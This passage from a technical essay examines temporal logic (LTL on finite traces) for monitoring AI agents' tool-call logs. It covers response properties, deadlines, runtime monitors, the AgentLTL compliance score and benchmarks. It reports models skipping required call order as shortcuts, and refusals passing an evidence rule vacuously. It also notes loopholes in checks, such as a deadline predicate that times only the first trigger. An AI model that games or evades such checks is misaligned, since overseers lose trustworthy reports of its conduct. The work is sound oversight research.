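With these clauses, □◇p (stability) and ◇□p (persistence) are equivalent, because each is true exactly when p holds at the last position. If □◇p is true, then ◇p is true at the last position, so p must hold there. Conversely, if p holds at the last position, every position has a p at or after it. ◇□p requires p to hold from some position through the end of the log, and the last position alone is enough. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting □ and ◇ directly is not meaningful on finite sequences.

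On a finite record, the response property □(p → ◇q) keeps more of its meaning than the always-eventually property does. It holds exactly when no trigger is pending at the end, meaning that every p has a q at the same position or later.

Suppose an agent makes six calls:

| Formula | 0 search | 1 read | 2 cite | 3 search | 4 cite | 5 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | T | F | F | T | F | F |
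| c | F | F | T | F | T | F |
| ◇c | T | T | T | T | T | F |
| □◇c | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| □c | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| ◇□c | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| s → ◇c | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| □(s → ◇c) | T | T | T | T | T | T |

The agent cited after both searches, so the response property is true. □◇c and ◇□c are false, but only because the agent read one more file at the end. All three formulas would be true if it had stopped after position 4 and false if it had stopped after position 3.

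The collapse also affects graded truth values. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give each proposition a value between 0 and 1 and use the value of a formula as a training reward. "Always" takes the lowest value from the current position to the end, and "eventually" takes the highest. One of their formulas for balancing a pole on a cart is ◇□(reach goal), which they describe as persistence. Its value is found by taking the lowest value in each stretch that runs to the end, then choosing the highest of these. Every such stretch includes the last position, so none can score higher than the last position alone, and on a completed run the formula measures only the final state. Graded rewards still beat true-or-false ones in 11 of 12 environments on a separate measure of task completion.

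The agent often chooses when to stop, so it often determines where the log ends. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call at run time and requires the agent to meet its obligations before the run ends. The system's propositions have parameters, such as a trip's origin and destination, which it fills in with specific places during the run. A rule can therefore connect a booking with the distance check for the same trip.

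### A run still in progress

An operator may want to know about a violation before the run is over. A monitor, which is a program that reads the calls as they happen, can return one of three verdicts on the calls so far:

- True, if every possible continuation satisfies the formula.
- False, if every possible continuation violates it.
- Undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

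*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) notes that a finite beginning can show that a safety property is violated or a guarantee property is satisfied. For □(p → ◇q), the verdict after any finite beginning is "undecided", as with the delivery robot in the first section, because the rest of the trajectory can still make the formula true or false. It is true if the next step contains q and p never occurs after that, and false if the next step contains p but not q and q never occurs after that. This assumes that the agent and its environment can produce both continuations.

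A monitor for a response property therefore has to keep track of something more useful than the verdict. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) describe a monitor that rewrites the formula after each step, so that it states what the rest of the run has to satisfy. For the citation rule, the unfolding laws give:

| After this step | The rest of the run has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | □(s → ◇c) |
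| search | ◇c ∧ □(s → ◇c) |
| read | ◇c ∧ □(s → ◇c) |
| cite | □(s → ◇c) |

The formula takes only these two forms, however long the run, and they correspond to the two values of the pending bit. If the formula contains ◇c, the agent would break the rule by stopping now. An extended version of Alamdari and colleagues' monitor also predicts and intervenes. Prediction suits response properties well because an operator can act when a citation looks unlikely, even while the verdict is undecided.

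### Deadlines

Adding a deadline to a response property makes its violations detectable on a finite record. Let ◇≤k q mean "q within k steps", written out as q ∨ ○q ∨ ○○q ∨ …, with at most k ○s in a row. If a trajectory violates □(p → ◇≤k q), some trigger occurs at a position i and no response occurs from i to i + k. The trajectory up to i + k is enough to prove the violation, whatever happens next, so this is a safety property. The log above meets a deadline of two steps. With a deadline of one step, a monitor can return "false" at position 1, because the first search still has no citation. However, a monitor can never confirm the property during an open-ended run, because a later trigger may miss its deadline.

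If a log ends before a deadline has passed, the verdict can depend on whether the rule uses strong next (○) or weak next (●). Suppose a rule requires a citation within two steps of a search, and the agent stops immediately after searching. The rule is false with ○ because there was no citation, but true with ● because the agent still had time. Strong next is better for a finished task, and weak next is better for a log cut short by a crash.

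With a deadline of k steps, the monitor needs more than a single bit to track pending requests. It has to count how long the oldest pending request has waited, which takes k + 2 states, including one for "violated". Someone also has to choose k, and steps are a poor measure of time when one tool call takes a millisecond and another takes an hour.

Adding a deadline can also make a reliable system certain to fail. Suppose a server answers a request with probability 1/2 at each later step, so that it eventually answers every request with probability 1. With a deadline of ten steps, it misses one request in 1,024 on average, and a single miss makes the formula false whatever happens later. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a thousand requests is about 62%, and over an infinite trajectory with infinitely many requests it is 1.

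Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi studied a requirement between these two, in which a single bound on the waiting time must hold for all of the system's trajectories, but the specification doesn't fix that bound. A finite system that answers every request on every trajectory always meets this requirement, because the number of states is a bound. A system whose answers depend on a fairness assumption may not meet it. In the five-state system from the section on disturbances, every trajectory on which e2 doesn't repeat forever reaches the good states, but e2 can happen any number of times first, so no single bound works for all of these trajectories.

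You can't use a finite log to disprove that some bound on the wait exists, because a wait of 1,000 steps is compatible with a bound of 1,001. Requiring a bound without specifying it is therefore useful for checking a design, but someone monitoring a run needs a specific number.

### Event sequences in a three-agent system

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) adapts a rule language from hardware testing, where engineers check signal sequences in simulated chips. Its Python package, Oroboro, advances time one step whenever an agent is about to call a tool. Rules combine simple tests with operators such as "a, then b at the next event", "if a now, then b at the next event", "a or b", and "a repeated between n and m times". Each expression succeeds or fails after finitely many events. A rule requiring an expression to succeed from every position is therefore a safety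 property, and a monitor can detect a violation during the run.

The test system, from a Google tutorial, has a weather agent that hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. One of the rules is

□(g → ○(h ∧ ○w)),

where g is a transfer to the greeting agent, h is its call to the "say hello" tool and w is a transfer back to the weather agent. In ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, the checker found no violations. It flagged three of ten runs when a much smaller model, Llama 3.2, played the greeting and farewell agents. In one of them, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself. This broke the rule twice, because the mistaken transfer was also a new trigger and no "hello" came after it.

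The experiment shows that the checker catches this kind of mistake, but provides little evidence of how often the agents make it. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The rules are also so strict that an agent would violate them by making one harmless extra call before saying hello.

### AgentLTL: rules and scores

AgentLTL has a richer language. Each log entry contains a tool call's name, arguments, result and position. Built-in predicates express conditions such as "the agent called this tool with these arguments", "it called this tool exactly n times" or "it called these tools in this order". Users can define more predicates and combine them all with LTL operators. They can also write "for every x" and "for some x", where x ranges over values in the log, such as the files an agent opened.

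Some of the predicates are weaker than they look. WithinSteps, the deadline predicate, times only the first call of the trigger tool, so an agent that cites promptly after its first search but never after later ones still satisfies it. The appendix defines the built-in predicates over the whole log, not at a single position. Taken literally, □(Called(search) → ◇Called(cite)) would mean only that a log containing a search also contains a citation somewhere, which is the weaker "correlation" property from the section on servers. To write the true response property, a user would need a custom predicate, which can refer to the current position.

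Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a log is

1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

In one sample task, the rule weights add up to 46.5. An agent that breaks only a rule about the overall order of calls, with weight 4, scores about 0.91. An LTL formula that joined all the rules with "and" would be false for the same run. The score thus distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, but it depends on the weights. Elkoussy and Perez chose them so that rules about the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the total.

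### What the agents did

The benchmark has twelve kinds of task at five levels of difficulty, and a correct run takes 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools have uninformative names and do simple arithmetic. In one task, the agent calls tool_a with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each result to a total after doubling the odd ones, and stops when the total reaches a target. The rules for these tasks use only the built-in predicates for order, counts, branches and arguments, without □ or ◇, so the tasks don't test response properties.

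Seven models attempted the tasks, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the baseline, Elkoussy and Perez scored the finished logs. In "block-and-warn", a checker stopped any call that would break an enforceable rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In "soft-block", the checker blocked repeated calls too, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

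| Model | Correct answers, baseline | Compliance, baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
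| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

The models mostly chose the right tools and arguments but called the tools in the wrong order. Every model did worst on the rules about overall order, with pass rates between 11% and 69%. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when following the procedure takes a lot of work, such as making calls in parallel that should be made in sequence.

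Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the average across models went from 0.76 to 0.85. Correct answers increased by only about 2 percentage points on average. Soft-block gave an average of 0.75, slightly below the baseline, because a terminated agent can't recover from its mistakes. (The paper's text describes soft-block as the worst setting for four models, but its own figures show this for three.)

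The checker can enforce a rule only if the steps taken so far can establish a violation. A violation of an "eventually" rule can't be confirmed until the run is over. A deadline would make these rules enforceable, but at the last permitted step the checker would have to block every call except the required one.

### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks of 3 to 8 calls. Half the reward was for compliance, a quarter for correct answers, and a quarter for similarity to a reference log.

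| Test set | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Patterns not in training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Unfamiliar tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the model had stopped cycling through tools without making progress. The gains on new patterns and new names suggest that it learned something about following procedures, beyond memorising particular sequences. But the reward also depended on correct answers and on imitating the reference log, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the rules. The trained model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches.

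The paper lists further limits. The tools are artificial and never fail, and the training used one small model. Experts have to write the rules for real applications, and mistakes in the rules affect both the scores and the training. The rules are fixed before the run starts, so they can't adapt when, say, an empty search result makes a later step unnecessary. The current rules don't cover timing, privacy or coordination between agents, and the logic can't express properties that compare several runs.

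### Uncertain evidence

A tool log at least makes clear which call the agent made. A self-driving car has only noisy evidence about whether there is an obstacle ahead. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (2026), therefore replace true and false with an opinion, which divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for a proposition, n against it and the usual prior weight of 2,

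belief = r/(r + n + 2), disbelief = n/(r + n + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + n + 2).

Eight observations in favour and none against give a belief of 0.8. With one against, the same belief requires twelve in favour.

The logic can express response properties about beliefs, such as "whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it eventually believes it is stopping". The formula ◇φ counts as satisfied once the combined evidence for φ passes a threshold, and □φ as refuted once the evidence against it is strong enough. A monitor returns "satisfied", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

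The user chooses how to combine evidence from different moments, and this choice can change the verdict. In one test, the belief that the situation was safe started high, dropped suddenly and then recovered. Two of the three methods for combining evidence left □safe satisfied, while the third refuted it. Herd and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because a user can make the monitor more or less tolerant of brief sensor errors.

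That makes sense if φ is a lasting fact, such as "this sensor is reliable", because each observation adds evidence about it. It is less convincing for "the situation is safe", which can be true at one moment and false at the next. If the car was in danger for a second, no amount of evidence that it was safe before and after makes □safe true. Herd and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial data.

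### The log and the world

A compliant log doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the *AgentLTL* tests, Gemma-4-26B scored 96.5% for compliance on one kind of task but gave the right answer in only 6.7% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, answered 94% of all tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Whether an agent that breaks the procedure but answers correctly has failed depends on why the procedure exists. Elkoussy and Perez argue that a medical agent that skips a required check for contraindications has made a mistake even if its recommendation is right. For an arithmetic puzzle, the order of calls seems to matter much less.

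Procedure matters partly because an agent may answer from memory, which goes unnoticed until the world changes. To test for this, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 public software projects. Their rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-397B was correct about half the time, but none of its correct answers passed. When told to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, all three models passed more often, but for the two larger ones most of the added passes were refusals. A refusal contains no names to check, so it satisfies the rule vacuously, like the server that refuses all connections.

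The rule isn't a reliable test of support, either. A language model acting as a judge accepted 6.4% of the answers as supported by the log, while 20.9% passed the rule. The two verdicts agreed on 77.6% of the logs, which is possible only if more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's inference that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

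Even a well-supported answer depends on what the tools return. If an email tool returns "sent" and the message then bounces, a rule about the call and its result is true even though nobody received the email. A designer can add a proposition about the outcome, such as a reply from the recipient or a separate query to the database, when that evidence is available. Rules about events also miss errors in an agent's text. In the weather system's faulty run, the greeting agent told the user that it had no access to current weather conditions, although another agent could have looked them up. The checker caught the wrong transfer, but *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that the checker can't detect mistakes in what an agent writes.

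Elkoussy and Perez warn that enforcing rules by stopping an agent halfway through a transaction may leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose a travel agent has charged a customer's card, and the checker ends the run over an unrelated violation before the agent books the ticket. The customer has paid but has no ticket, and the rule "every payment leads to a booking" is false because the log ends with no booking after the payment.
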